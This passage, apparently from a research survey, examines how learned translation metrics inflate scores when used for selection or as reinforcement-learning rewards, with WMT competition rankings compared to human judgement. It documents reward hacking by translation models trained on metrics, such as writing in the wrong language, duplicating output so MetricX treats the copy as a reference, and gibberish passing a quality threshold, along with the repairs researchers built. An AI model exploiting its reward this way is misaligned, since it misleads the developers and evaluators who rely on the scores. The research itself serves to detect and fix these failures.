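The rest of the table supports the researchers' warning more strongly than their remedy. Replacing COMET with COMETKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX would have made the Tower system's ranking slightly less accurate, and replacing it with chrF would have made the ranking far less accurate. AutoRank, which combined several metrics but excluded COMET, did no better than those three learned metrics.

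Other versions of MintAdjust did better than the main one. The best one learned from all the other systems in the competition, took only reference-based metrics as input, and reached 0.866. But the researchers compared 18 versions on the same human ratings, so the best one's score is probably higher than it would be on a new test set.

MintAdjust also requires its users to know which metric caused the interference and to have translations from at least one unaffected system. Competition organisers may lack both. In 2024 they received the Tower system's MBR output but no greedy version. Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's translations instead worked almost as well (0.826), but outsiders can seldom confirm how a commercial model was trained. If the supposedly unaffected system had also benefited from COMET, the random forest would be trained on inflated scores and correct too little. A model trained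 on metric-filtered data from the start may have no unaffected version.

### Selecting with several metrics at once

Developers can also reduce interference by selecting translations with more than one metric. In 2022, *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* tested a two-step procedure in which a reranker combining several quality scores narrowed the pool, and MBR decoding with COMET then chose the final translation. On a scale where 100 means no errors, human annotators gave the two-step procedure 95.4 and 86.8 in two language pairs, compared with 94.4 and 83.7 for MBR decoding with COMET alone. Major errors fell from 161 to 138 and from 182 to 134, although critical errors in the second pair rose from 40 to 45.

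Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that learned metrics, compared with human ratings, overestimated the quality of translations that MBR decoding had selected with the same metric, and also of those selected with other learned metrics. When the researchers selected translations with an ensemble of several metrics, human raters rated them better than those selected with a single metric.

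The calculation with metrics A and B suggests why an ensemble helps and why its benefit is limited. When translations are selected with A alone, one third of the gain is real. Selecting with the average of A and B halves the variance from their separate errors, which raises the real share to two fifths. With more metrics of the same kind, the real share approaches one half, because averaging does not remove the error common to all of them.

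Selecting translations with an ensemble also leaves fewer unused metrics for evaluation. Pombal and colleagues suggest that competition organisers could allow some metrics during development and reserve others for evaluation. They add that the two groups would rarely be fully independent, because many metrics are related.

Soetedjo and colleagues later looked for the cause in the selection procedure. They found the same overfitting in two variants of MBR decoding, so averaging the scores differently doesn't prevent it. Their own method uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to split MBR decoding's table of pairwise scores into a sum of simple patterns. It keeps the few strongest patterns, discards the rest as noise, and chooses the candidate with the best average in the cleaned table.

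With learned metrics, cleaning the table this way raised the scores on metrics that had not been used for selection. It should work well against erratic scores for particular pairs of candidates. But if a metric overrates a candidate in every comparison, the error forms a strong pattern in the table, and cleaning would probably not remove it.

Wu and colleagues used language models' votes instead of a metric to select translations in their 2026 WMT system. They report that these selections agreed much better with human judgement than standard metric-based selections did.

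### How much of the gain is real

Selection often improves translations, so part of a higher score reflects real improvement. Automatic metrics can't measure how large that part is, because metrics related to the one used for selection give inflated scores, and those that match wording, like chrF, may score the selected translations too low. Human ratings of the same translations are needed to separate real improvement from inflation.

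Freitag and colleagues collected such ratings for several metrics in their 2021 English–German experiment, which used 1,000 candidate translations per sentence. YiSi, in the table below, compares words by meaning but was not trained on human ratings. The human score is the MQM penalty, so lower is better. Ordinary beam search scored 2.03.

| Selected with | That metric's score, beam search | That metric's score, selected | Human penalty |
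|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, sentence version | 34.2 | 34.8 | 1.86 |
| chrF | 62.5 | 64.1 | 2.14 |
| YiSi | 85.3 | 86.0 | 2.45 |
| BLEURT, first version | 26.8 | 50.0 | 1.57 |
| BLEURT, second version | 71.6 | 79.0 | 1.66 |

Every metric's own score rose, but professional translators judged that the translations got worse with chrF and YiSi. Only the two BLEURT selections were significantly better than beam search. An evaluator who saw only the second and third columns could not have told which selections had improved the translations.

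The human translation in the same experiment lets us estimate how inflated the successful scores were. Its penalty was 0.39, which was 1.64 points lower than beam search's. Selecting with the second version of BLEURT closed 22% of that gap. On BLEURT's own scale, the human translation scored 4.0 points higher than beam search, and selection gained 7.4 points, or 185% of the gap. With the first version, selection closed 28% of the penalty gap and gained 225% of the BLEURT gap. These percentages are only a rough guide because the two scales may not be proportional.

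Larger pools have since produced larger real gains. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated 1,024 candidates per segment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and kept the one that COMETKiwi scored highest. Four bilingual annotators then gave the English–Japanese output ESA scores out of 100.

| Model size (parameters) | One candidate | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
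|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The annotators rated only 50 segments per model, so small differences mean little, but the gains for the weaker models are too large to dismiss. In their ratings, the 7-billion-parameter model with selection overtook the 14-billion-parameter model without selection, although BLEU and chrF++ still ranked the larger model higher. A fall in chrF, such as the one Pombal and colleagues observed, is therefore not enough to show that selection made the translations worse.

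Stronger models gained less, partly because they had less room to improve. QE models may also be worse at choosing among good translations. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found that an earlier QE version of COMET tracked quality better for traditional translation systems than for language models, with average rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.43. Both figures may be too high because the study measured quality with a related metric, the reference-based version of COMET. The study's human editors often did not choose the candidate that the QE model had ranked first.

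Tan and colleagues also found that selection appeared to harm translation from English into Icelandic. All but the largest Qwen2.5 model often mixed other languages, such as Chinese, into their translations. As the pool of candidate translations grew, these models' scores rose steadily on every learned metric, including those not used for selection, while their BLEU and chrF++ scores fell sharply. The researchers collected no human ratings for Icelandic, but their examples contain severe language mixing that the learned metrics failed to penalise. An evaluator who followed the usual advice to switch to a different learned metric would have recorded an improvement.

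## Experiments that train translation systems on a metric

Developers can use a metric as the reward in training as well as to select translations. Training on the metric builds its errors into the model. Since 2024, several research groups have documented this effect and tried to repair the reward.

### How a metric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out different outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high rewards. In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several translations of the same sentence, and the algorithm compares each one's reward with those of the group:

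advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Most set-ups also penalize the model for moving too far from the original model. If the reward comes from a QE model, training needs no reference translations, so the method suits languages with little translated text.

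Suppose a model writes four translations with rewards of −4, −4, −4 and −2, and the last is in the wrong language. The last translation's advantage is 1.7, while the others get −0.6. The two-point scoring error therefore pushes the model strongly towards the wrong language, and more of the next group will probably be in that language.

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler method that generates eight translations and trains the translation model on the one that a quality estimation (QE) model scores highest. For a Chinese phrase about drinking Red Label whisky, the QE model gave a correct English translation a reward of 2.84, but gave 5.60 to a version that added advice about responsible drinking and 4.58 to a German translation. Such errors could stay rare for much of training and then surge while the reward kept rising.

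In one set-up for languages with little data, the BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4 while the COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6, so an evaluator who used only COMET would have reported an improvement. The reward was a quality estimation (QE) version of COMET, so both models probably failed to penalize output in the wrong language.

He and colleagues then excluded every candidate that was in the wrong language or had an implausible length. In the same set-up, BLEURT now rose to 65.9. They also had professional translators compare a Chinese–English model's output from before and after the repaired training. The translators rated the trained model's output equal or better for 92.5% of sentences into Chinese and 87.3% into English.

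### What a model learned from MetricX

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, found similar faults in a stronger and newer metric. They wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations, using only untranslated text, so they needed a QE model as the reward. They chose MetricX, whose scores run from −25 to 0. Here is how it scored four faulty outputs for an English sentence that the model was supposed to translate into Chinese:

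| Output | MetricX |
|---|---|
| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| A paraphrase in English | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 |
| A Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 |

MetricX imitates the MQM scale, so its penalty for the Korean translation was equivalent to about two minor errors. xCOMET, the other learned metric examined, gave the same translation 97.9 out of 100.

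Training amplified these faults. In some language directions, the models ended up repeating the source sentence instead of translating it. LLaMAX, a multilingual language model with 8 billion parameters, originally wrote in the wrong language 7.7% of the time. After training with MetricX as the only reward, it did so 92.4% of the time.

A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, learned to write every translation twice. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and it receives all its inputs as one continuous text. The researchers think the metric processed the second copy as a human reference that the translation matched perfectly. Larger models didn't learn to do this.

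### Why each check needed another

The repaired method, called WALAR, adds two checks to MetricX. The first matches words in the source with words in the translation, using a language model that places words with similar meanings close together. It then calculates an F1 score:

precision = matched words ÷ words in the translation

recall = matched words ÷ words in the source

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

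Adding content to a translation lowers precision, and omitting content lowers recall. Suppose a 20-word source has a 20-word translation and 16 words match, so F1 is 0.80. If the model pads the translation to 40 words without adding matches, precision halves and F1 falls to 0.53.

The word check ignores which language the words belong to. It can even give especially high scores to words copied straight from the source, so on its own it would encourage the model to leave text untranslated. The second check therefore uses a language identification program, GlotLID. GlotLID often missed translations that mixed languages, so the researchers added another program, MaskLID, which finds the foreign passages and removes them before the word check. Copied words then earn nothing. The complete reward is:

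reward = −25 if the translation is in the wrong language

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1 otherwise

In the padding example, the drop in F1 subtracts 5.3 points, and a better MetricX score could outweigh that loss only if the shorter translation had scored below −5.3.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with different versions of the reward to measure what each part contributed. In the table, length is the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per translation. The last two columns cover translation from seven test languages. spBLEU is a form of BLEU that splits text into word pieces so that it can be used across many languages.

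| Reward | Wrong language | Length | spBLEU | Adjusted xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX + language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX + both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | | |

"Adjusted" means that a translation gets the metric's lowest possible score if GlotLID identifies it as being in the wrong language. The researchers adjusted MetricX in the same way for evaluation.

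The language check fixed the most obvious failure, but the model still wrote too much, and its spBLEU stayed below the original model's. The word check brought its translations close to the references in length and raised spBLEU by almost six points. The paper describes the full reward as the best on both metrics, but the adjusted xCOMET score it reports is slightly higher without the word check.

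### When the metrics prefer the unrepaired reward

The researchers also varied the weight of the word check, using a separate set of sentences:

| Weight of F1 | spBLEU | Adjusted MetricX | Adjusted xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

The model trained without the word check got the best MetricX score, so a developer who used MetricX to choose the check's weight would have dropped the check. Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because it gave the best spBLEU score. They reasoned that training on one neural metric could inflate the scores of others.

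spBLEU isn't neutral either. It rewards wording close to the reference, and a check that matches words one by one also encourages literal wording. The lengths in the earlier table are stronger evidence that the word check fixed a real fault, because they don't depend on any judgement of quality.

With the full reward, LLaMAX's average spBLEU across 1,414 language directions rose from 17.3 to 19.5. Its average score from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which graded the translations against human references, rose from 57.3 to 67.0 out of 100.

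Native speakers compared the trained and original models in two translation directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model on 42% of examples and the original on 24%, and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. These judgements confirm that training helped in both directions. They don't isolate the effect of the word check, because the annotators never saw output from a model trained without it.

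### Making speed depend on quality

Training a system for simultaneous translation requires a reward for speed as well as quality. Speed is easier to improve, because the system can reduce its delay by writing something early, whether or not it is right. Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, designed a reward that gives no credit for speed until the translation is good enough. Two of them had also worked on WALAR.

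Their method divides each long translation into sentences and scores every sentence for quality with MetricX and for delay with LAAL, the latency metric that corrects for long output. The delay counts only if quality reaches a threshold:

latency score = LAAL if MetricX is −5 or better

latency score = 10 seconds if MetricX is below −5

In an invented example, a hasty translation scores −9 on MetricX with a delay of 0.8 seconds, and a careful one scores −3 with a delay of 2 seconds. The hasty translation is 1.2 seconds faster, but the threshold raises its latency score to 10 seconds, 8 seconds worse than the careful one's.

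The method then averages each score over the sentences, puts the two averages on a common scale and combines them:

reward = standardised quality − 0.5 × standardised latency

The next table compares this reward with simpler ones. The latency-cap row follows *SeqPO-SiMT* (2025), which standardises both scores and limits how much the model can gain from low latency.

| Training | Latency (ms) | MetricX | xCOMET | BLEU |
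|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,216 | −4.52 | 0.735 | 44.5 |
| No threshold | 1,555 | −3.41 | 0.798 | 41.1 |
| Latency cap | 1,805 | −3.39 | 0.806 | 42.2 |
| Threshold on the whole passage | 1,544 | −3.27 | 0.816 | 42.8 |
| Threshold on each sentence | 1,383 | −3.21 | 0.823 | 43.4 |

Applying the threshold to each sentence made the system 172 ms faster than using no threshold and improved all the quality scores. However, the table contains no case of the exploit the threshold was designed to prevent, which is speaking early and badly. Even the system trained without a threshold was slower than the original, and its MetricX and xCOMET scores were better.

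Putting the two scores on a common scale may already have prevented it. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when GRPO adds several rewards, the reward with the largest variance dominates. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum correlates at 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second. The model learns almost entirely from the second, even if the developer considers both equally important.

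The threshold's value also matters. When Ouyang and colleagues raised it to −3, latency increased substantially, probably because fewer sentences qualified for the speed reward. At −7 or −9, the system became faster but translated less well.

### Gibberish above the threshold

A quality threshold protects against bad translations only if the metric scores them low. In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues divided the output with mWERSegmenter, the older tool that had also distorted latency scores. For the speaker's sentence "There is a technique element too," the trained system's Chinese output meant "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX gave it −0.53, far above the threshold of −5.

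mWERSegmenter always assigns some output to each reference sentence, even if the two have nothing in common. The researchers replaced it with SEGALE, which can leave a sentence unmatched, and gave unmatched sentences the worst score for both quality and latency. In long-form translation, the segmenter is therefore part of the reward, and a model can exploit its errors as well as the metric's.

Some problems remained after this repair. Every trained system in the table has a lower BLEU score than the original, and the researchers report that grading by a Gemini model supported their concern about reward hacking (exploiting a reward). In a manual comparison of 100 outputs, they found that the new system phrased 28 more smoothly and translated another 10 more faithfully, but left something out in 6. One omission was the explanation that parts of a diagram might contain errors "as they are grayed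 out". The Chinese sentence read well without it, and the researchers suspect that MetricX gives more weight to fluency than to completeness.

### Retraining the reward model

WALAR and the quality threshold keep the reward fixed during training, whereas *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) updates it as the translation system changes. Li, Yu and colleagues worked on Chinese–English subtitles for the video company Bilibili. They began with a conventional reward model trained to score GPT-4o's translations above those of Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller model they wanted to improve. The reward model could tell the two models' translations apart 99.5% of the time.

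Training Qwen on this reward worked poorly. The reward rose steadily, but Qwen began adding content that wasn't in the source, and it did worse than a version trained simply to copy GPT-4o's translations. In GPT-4o's grading, Qwen first approached the stronger translations and then fell behind again.

The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the translator. The reward model had learned from Qwen's original mistakes, but Qwen made different ones as training went on. They also trained Qwen without a penalty for moving away from the original model, which may have made the problem worse.

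RIVAL alternates between two steps. First, the reward model learns to distinguish GPT-4o's translations from Qwen's latest ones and some from earlier rounds. Then Qwen trains on the updated reward. The table shows the results for subtitles, whose accuracy GPT-4o graded from 1 to 4.

| System | Accuracy | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Qwen trained to copy GPT-4o | 2.97 | 65.89 |
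| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 |

The first update to the reward model, before the second round, brought a clear gain. The third round lost over a third of that gain, although the COMETKiwi score kept rising. GPT-4o wrote the model translations and graded the results, so it may have favoured output that resembled its own. Li and colleagues compared its grades with those of three human annotators and found them largely consistent.

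They suspect that a reward based only on preferences gives the model too much freedom, so they also trained the reward model to predict BLEU. On English–Chinese data from WMT, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 between the first and third rounds without this addition, while COMETKiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMETKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. The improvement didn't extend to English–German, which was not part of the training. BLEU there fell from the original model's 27.2 to 25.3, though it fell to 22.2 when the model copied stronger translations instead.

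*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar divergence between metrics. When COMET or COMETKiwi was the only quality reward, BLEU dropped quickly because the model wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. The paper's remedy is a reward that combines BLEU with COMET.

### What each repair depends on

Added checks work well when somebody already knows the fault. He et al. and Liu et al. both designed theirs after finding the errors in their models' output. Such checks are precise, but they cover only the faults that researchers have noticed, and developers keep adding more checks. In *SimPOTrans*, for example, the best results came from combining a penalty for repetition with a reward for following the source's word order.

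Ichihara and colleagues compared a specific check with a more general repair. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with BLEURT and a readability score as rewards. The readability score varied more and dominated training, and the model learned to score well by not writing Chinese. The general repair standardises each reward before adding them together. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

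| Training | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | |
| Ordinary GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| With a language penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| With standardised rewards | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| With both | 0.6% | 74.0% |

The language penalty removed slightly more of the wrong-language output than standardising the rewards did, but standardising didn't require anyone to know about the fault. Standardising works only if at least one of the rewards penalises the bad output, so it couldn't have helped when MetricX was the only reward.

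With a quality threshold, developers do not have to list the ways a fast translation can be bad. However, the threshold relies entirely on the quality metric, so gibberish that scores −0.53 still gets credit for speed. Thresholds suit cases where one goal is easy to exploit and developers have a more trustworthy measure of the other.

A retrained reward can respond to faults that nobody has described, as long as they distinguish the current system from a stronger one, so it needs a stronger translator to learn from. It may also learn to recognise that translator's style instead of its quality. Li and colleagues attribute the 99.5% accuracy to how uniform their data were, so the figure doesn't prove that the reward model had learned to recognise translation quality.

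The three approaches can be combined, since they address different weaknesses. Nobody has tested them against one another on the same model and languages, so the published gains don't show which one works best.

### Using a repaired reward for evaluation

The same software can serve as both a metric and a reward. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested COMETKiwi, a metric then three years old, on a benchmark for reward models, where the task was to identify which of two translations human raters had preferred. COMETKiwi has 550 million parameters, but it did about as well as much larger language models on translation into German and better than all of them on translation into Chinese.

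WALAR's reward could therefore serve as a metric for systems whose developers had not used it, and it would catch output in the wrong language that MetricX alone would miss. However, its word check would introduce a bias towards literal translation, because a good translation of an idiom may share few matching words with the source. For the French *Il pleut des cordes*, it would probably favour "It is raining ropes" over "It is pouring".

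The score is much less informative for a system trained on that reward, because training has already pushed the output towards whatever the checks still overrate. This is another case of metric interference, which can affect individual checks too. Liu and colleagues used GlotLID both in the reward and to adjust the evaluation scores. If the model had learned to produce text that GlotLID misidentified, neither the reward nor the adjusted metrics would have shown the problem. Adjusting the scores with a different language identification program would have been a better test.

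A separate metric must also detect faults that the checks were not built to find. For example, a word check might accept a wrong year, which COMET hardly penalised. He et al. warn that their rules for length and language largely miss invented content. Ouyang et al. found omissions small enough that the sentence stayed fluent and MetricX could still score it highly.

Adding BLEU to the reward makes metric exploitation harder to detect. BLEU revealed the problem in *Translation with Thought* and in RIVAL's preference-only training because neither used it in training. Once BLEU is part of the reward, a higher BLEU score is no longer independent evidence that the translations have improved.

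Human judgement remains the best check, but it covers little of what these systems do. WALAR's annotators compared translations in only two of the language directions, while the automatic evaluation covered 1,414. For nearly all of these, the evidence consists of spBLEU, Gemini's grades and adjusted versions of two learned metrics, one of which had also supplied the training reward.

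## Comparing automatic rankings with human judgement at annual competitions

Annual competitions pay for far more human ratings than most research groups could afford. Their organisers also score the same translations with automatic metrics and publish both sets of results, so anyone can see where the two rankings differ. Since 2005, these comparisons have revealed systems that metrics ranked wrongly, but they rarely show why.

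### The entry that BLEU ranked sixth

In 2005 NIST, the US standards agency, ran an Arabic–English translation competition. BLEU ranked one entry sixth, while human judges ranked it first. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) analysed the case in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. English speakers had produced the entry by choosing among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then editing the result. The six other entries in the analysis came from statistical systems trained on the same translated texts, and most of the developers had tuned their systems to score well on BLEU.

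Among those six systems, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' ratings of adequacy, which is how much of the meaning a translation keeps. With the edited entry included, the figure fell to 14%. For fluency it fell from 74% to 0.2%.

With only seven entries, one unusual entry can change a correlation this much, so the percentages are a poor guide to BLEU's general accuracy. Callison-Burch had also helped to produce the edited entry and had an interest in the result. But the paper found a similar problem with Systran, a commercial system that used hand-written rules, which BLEU ranked below statistical systems whose translations people liked less. A metric that ranks similar systems well can evidently fail on one built differently.

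### The automatic winner of 2024

The automatic ranking at WMT in 2024 overrated an entry, unlike in 2005, when the metric underrated the best one. Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, led the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that it won eight of them in the human evaluation, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine. Several systems can win the same pair because WMT groups systems together if their human scores don't differ reliably.

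Tower was still the best system any team had entered, so the automatic ranking exaggerated a real strength. The organisers thought the exaggeration probably arose because Unbabel had used COMET for MBR decoding and they themselves had used COMET for the ranking.

According to Pombal and colleagues, the automatic ranking left out the version of COMET that Tower had used, so the overlap was probably with related metrics instead.

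### How the 2025 ranking combined five metrics

The next year's organisers used more kinds of metric to avoid relying too heavily on any one kind. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems using three learned metrics (COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX) and two language models (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A). The language models graded the systems' output without reference translations, following instructions called GEMBA-ESA.

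The five metrics use different scales, so the organisers converted each system's average score on each metric:

scaled score = (system's score − median score) ÷ (best score − 25th-percentile score)

Dividing by the distance from the 25th percentile to the top score keeps a few very poor systems from shrinking the differences among the others. The organisers then averaged the five scaled scores and rescaled the result so that the best system scored 1 and the worst scored the total number of systems.

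The table applies this formula to two of the 37 systems that translated English into Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT is a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model from Google. A positive number in the last column favours Shy-hunyuan-MT.

| Metric | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Difference after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi | 0.658 | 0.552 | +0.80 |
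| xCOMET | 0.388 | 0.267 | +0.72 |
| MetricX | −5.7 | −7.6 | +0.45 |
| Command A | 76.3 | 79.5 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | −0.33 |

The average difference is 0.30 in favour of Shy-hunyuan-MT. In the published ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 1.0 and Gemini scored 5.6, with six other systems between them. If the organisers had used only the two language models, the same formula would have ranked Gemini first and Shy-hunyuan-MT eighth.

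The same split was milder for English–Czech, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on all three learned metrics and third with both language models. Averaging the five scores hid this disagreement. The learned metrics tend to make similar mistakes, and because they supplied three of the five scores, they could outweigh the language models. The language models weren't neutral either, since GPT-4.1 and Command A were both in the competition, and GPT-4.1 gave its own Arabic translations the second-highest grade.

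The organisers warned at the top of the document that the ranking might favour systems that used QE reranking or MBR decoding. They had added GEMBA-ESA partly to reduce that bias, but noted that some teams had already used it as a training reward. They published the ranking only to help teams write their system papers.

### What the human judges found in 2025

Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. In the final results, Kocmi and colleagues report that human evaluators scored it considerably lower than the top systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 language pairs.

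As in 2024, the system that the automatic metrics ranked first was a good one, though they wrongly placed it above much larger models. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best entry in the constrained category, which is for openly released models of at most 20 billion parameters, and was among the category's winners in 10 language pairs.

The one pair Shy-hunyuan-MT did not lead was English–Bhojpuri, where it came 21st of 35. The organisers ranked that pair only by chrF++, which counts shared characters and words, because nobody had established that the learned metrics worked for Bhojpuri. They ranked English–Maasai by chrF++ alone for the same reason, yet their count implies that Shy-hunyuan-MT led that pair. Its low rank for English–Bhojpuri may therefore reflect weakness at Bhojpuri rather than the absence of learned metrics.

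Metric interference is plausible because the training reward Tencent describes overlapped with the organisers' ranking. The company's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), which covers the model family behind the entry, describes reinforcement learning with a reward that included xCOMET and grades from a DeepSeek model with GEMBA-style instructions. The organisers' ranking used a smaller version of xCOMET and GEMBA instructions with two other language models.

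This overlap doesn't prove that the reward caused the gap. To measure the reward's effect, someone would have to train the same model without xCOMET and have people judge both versions. The Arabic scores also complicate the explanation, because Shy-hunyuan-MT did not lead with either GEMBA judge even though its developers had used a similar judge in training. The comparison shows that the automatic ranking was wrong about this system, but not how much of the error came from the reward, the choice of metrics or other features of the model's style.

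### When metrics decide which systems people judge

Human evaluation corrected the ranking of the systems it covered, but the organisers had used automatic scores to choose those systems. There were 36 teams, and the organisers could not afford human evaluation for all of them. For each language pair, they first took the eight constrained systems with the best automatic scores, then filled the remaining places, usually up to 18, with the highest-scoring of the other systems. For systems that were not selected, the automatic rank became the official result.

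An inflated score could therefore do lasting harm to a competitor. Suppose a system deserves 18th place, but two weaker systems that trained on the metrics move ahead of it. It drops to 20th and gets no human evaluation, so its rank stays uncorrected even though the judges may later find that the other two systems' scores were inflated.

An overrated winner can also influence later systems. In its advice for 2026, WMT recommended that teams build on the previous year's constrained systems and provided a tutorial for adapting Hunyuan. This gives small teams a strong start, but if Hunyuan did learn a style that metrics overrate, systems built on it could inherit that style even if their developers never used a metric as a reward.

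### Human evaluation for nearly every system in 2026

In March 2026 the organisers announced that people would evaluate all systems, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics" (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). The detailed rules, however, allowed the organisers to leave out broken systems and, if there were too many entries, the worst unconstrained ones. The organisers also ended the preliminary ranking, so no team could advertise a first place that human judges might later overturn.

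To afford this, WMT adopted dynamic sampling, in which people judge weak systems less and less often as the evaluation proceeds. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, describe several ways to do it. In the simplest one they recommend, annotators first judge a few translations from every system. After that, the chance that a system is next depends on its current rank:

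chance of selection = (1 ÷ rank) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/number of systems)

With four systems, the current leader gets 48% of the new judgements and the others get 24%, 16% and 12%. With 18 systems, the leader gets about 29% and the last system 1.6%. A system that starts badly can recover, because the ranks change as scores come in and every system keeps some chance of selection.

The researchers tested the method by replaying judgements from 37 WMT evaluations held between 2023 and 2025. They measured how closely each method's ranking matched the ranking from all the judgements, giving much more weight to the top places. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, rank-based sampling averaged 0.951 over different budgets, compared with 0.924 when every system got the same number of judgements. If there are no ties, the weighted share of pairs in the wrong order was about 2.5% with rank-based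 sampling and 3.8% with equal numbers of judgements.

This gain comes with less precision lower in the ranking. A team that wants to know whether its system is 14th or 16th learns less than it would have under equal sampling. Before 2026, though, such a team might have had no human judgements of its system at all.

Dynamic sampling also creates a new way for a comparison to be unfair. If annotators start with the easiest texts, a weak system that they judge only a few times will have been tested mostly on easy texts. In the simulation, this order reduced rank-based sampling to 0.849, below the 0.873 for equal sampling. Putting the texts in random order avoids the problem. The researchers also tried correcting for difficulty with a simple model:

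score = quality of the system + difficulty of the text + random error

They used it to estimate the scores that annotators had not provided, then averaged over the same texts for every system. This raised rank-based sampling to 0.903 with the easiest texts first. It reached 0.962, better than random order, with the hardest texts first, adjusted for annotation time.

A replay can't show how annotators react to the new procedure. As an evaluation goes on, they see more and more good translations and may become stricter without noticing. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest more objective annotation instructions could reduce it.

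### Judging translations side by side

The 2026 competition also introduced contrastive annotation, in which a person sees several translations of a text together. Zouhar and colleagues had earlier tested this method on English–Japanese and checked whether the layout biased the scores. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference. Being shown beside a stronger translation lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, and by up to 1.4 points in one of the six comparisons.

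That is small compared with the 18.7-point gap between the best and worst systems in the test, but the top two were only 0.6 points apart. The researchers chose the translations on each screen at random, so every system's translations appeared beside strong and weak ones about equally often.

Dynamic sampling could upset this balance. A leading system gets most of its judgements late in the evaluation, when most of its neighbours are also leaders, while a weak system gets a larger share early, when its neighbours vary more in quality. The leaders' scores could therefore fall slightly compared with the rest, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Neither study tested the two methods together. Organisers could check for the effect by comparing the scores the same translation receives next to different neighbours.

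### How the metrics did in 2026

Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a conference programme, lists the organisers' report under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The resulting human scores also gave WMT a new yardstick for testing metrics. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent reproduces some of the results for the eight language directions to which WMT gave priority:

| Metric | Individual translations | Ranking of systems |
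|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The middle column shows how closely differences in metric scores between two translations follow the differences in their human scores. The last column is soft pairwise accuracy, the measure of system rankings that accounts for uncertainty. All three learned metrics ranked systems less accurately than chrF. A preliminary ranking based on these learned metrics would probably have misled people again.

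Gemini did best of the metrics in the table, but it would not have been a safe replacement, because Wu and colleagues had used an earlier version, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to select the translations in their 2026 entry.

They had a sound reason for choosing Gemini. They took about 200 texts in each of two language directions from the 2025 competition, sampled eight translations of each text, and tested how well different judges reproduced the order of the human scores. They scored each judge by the share of pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order, so random guessing averages zero.

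| Judge | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
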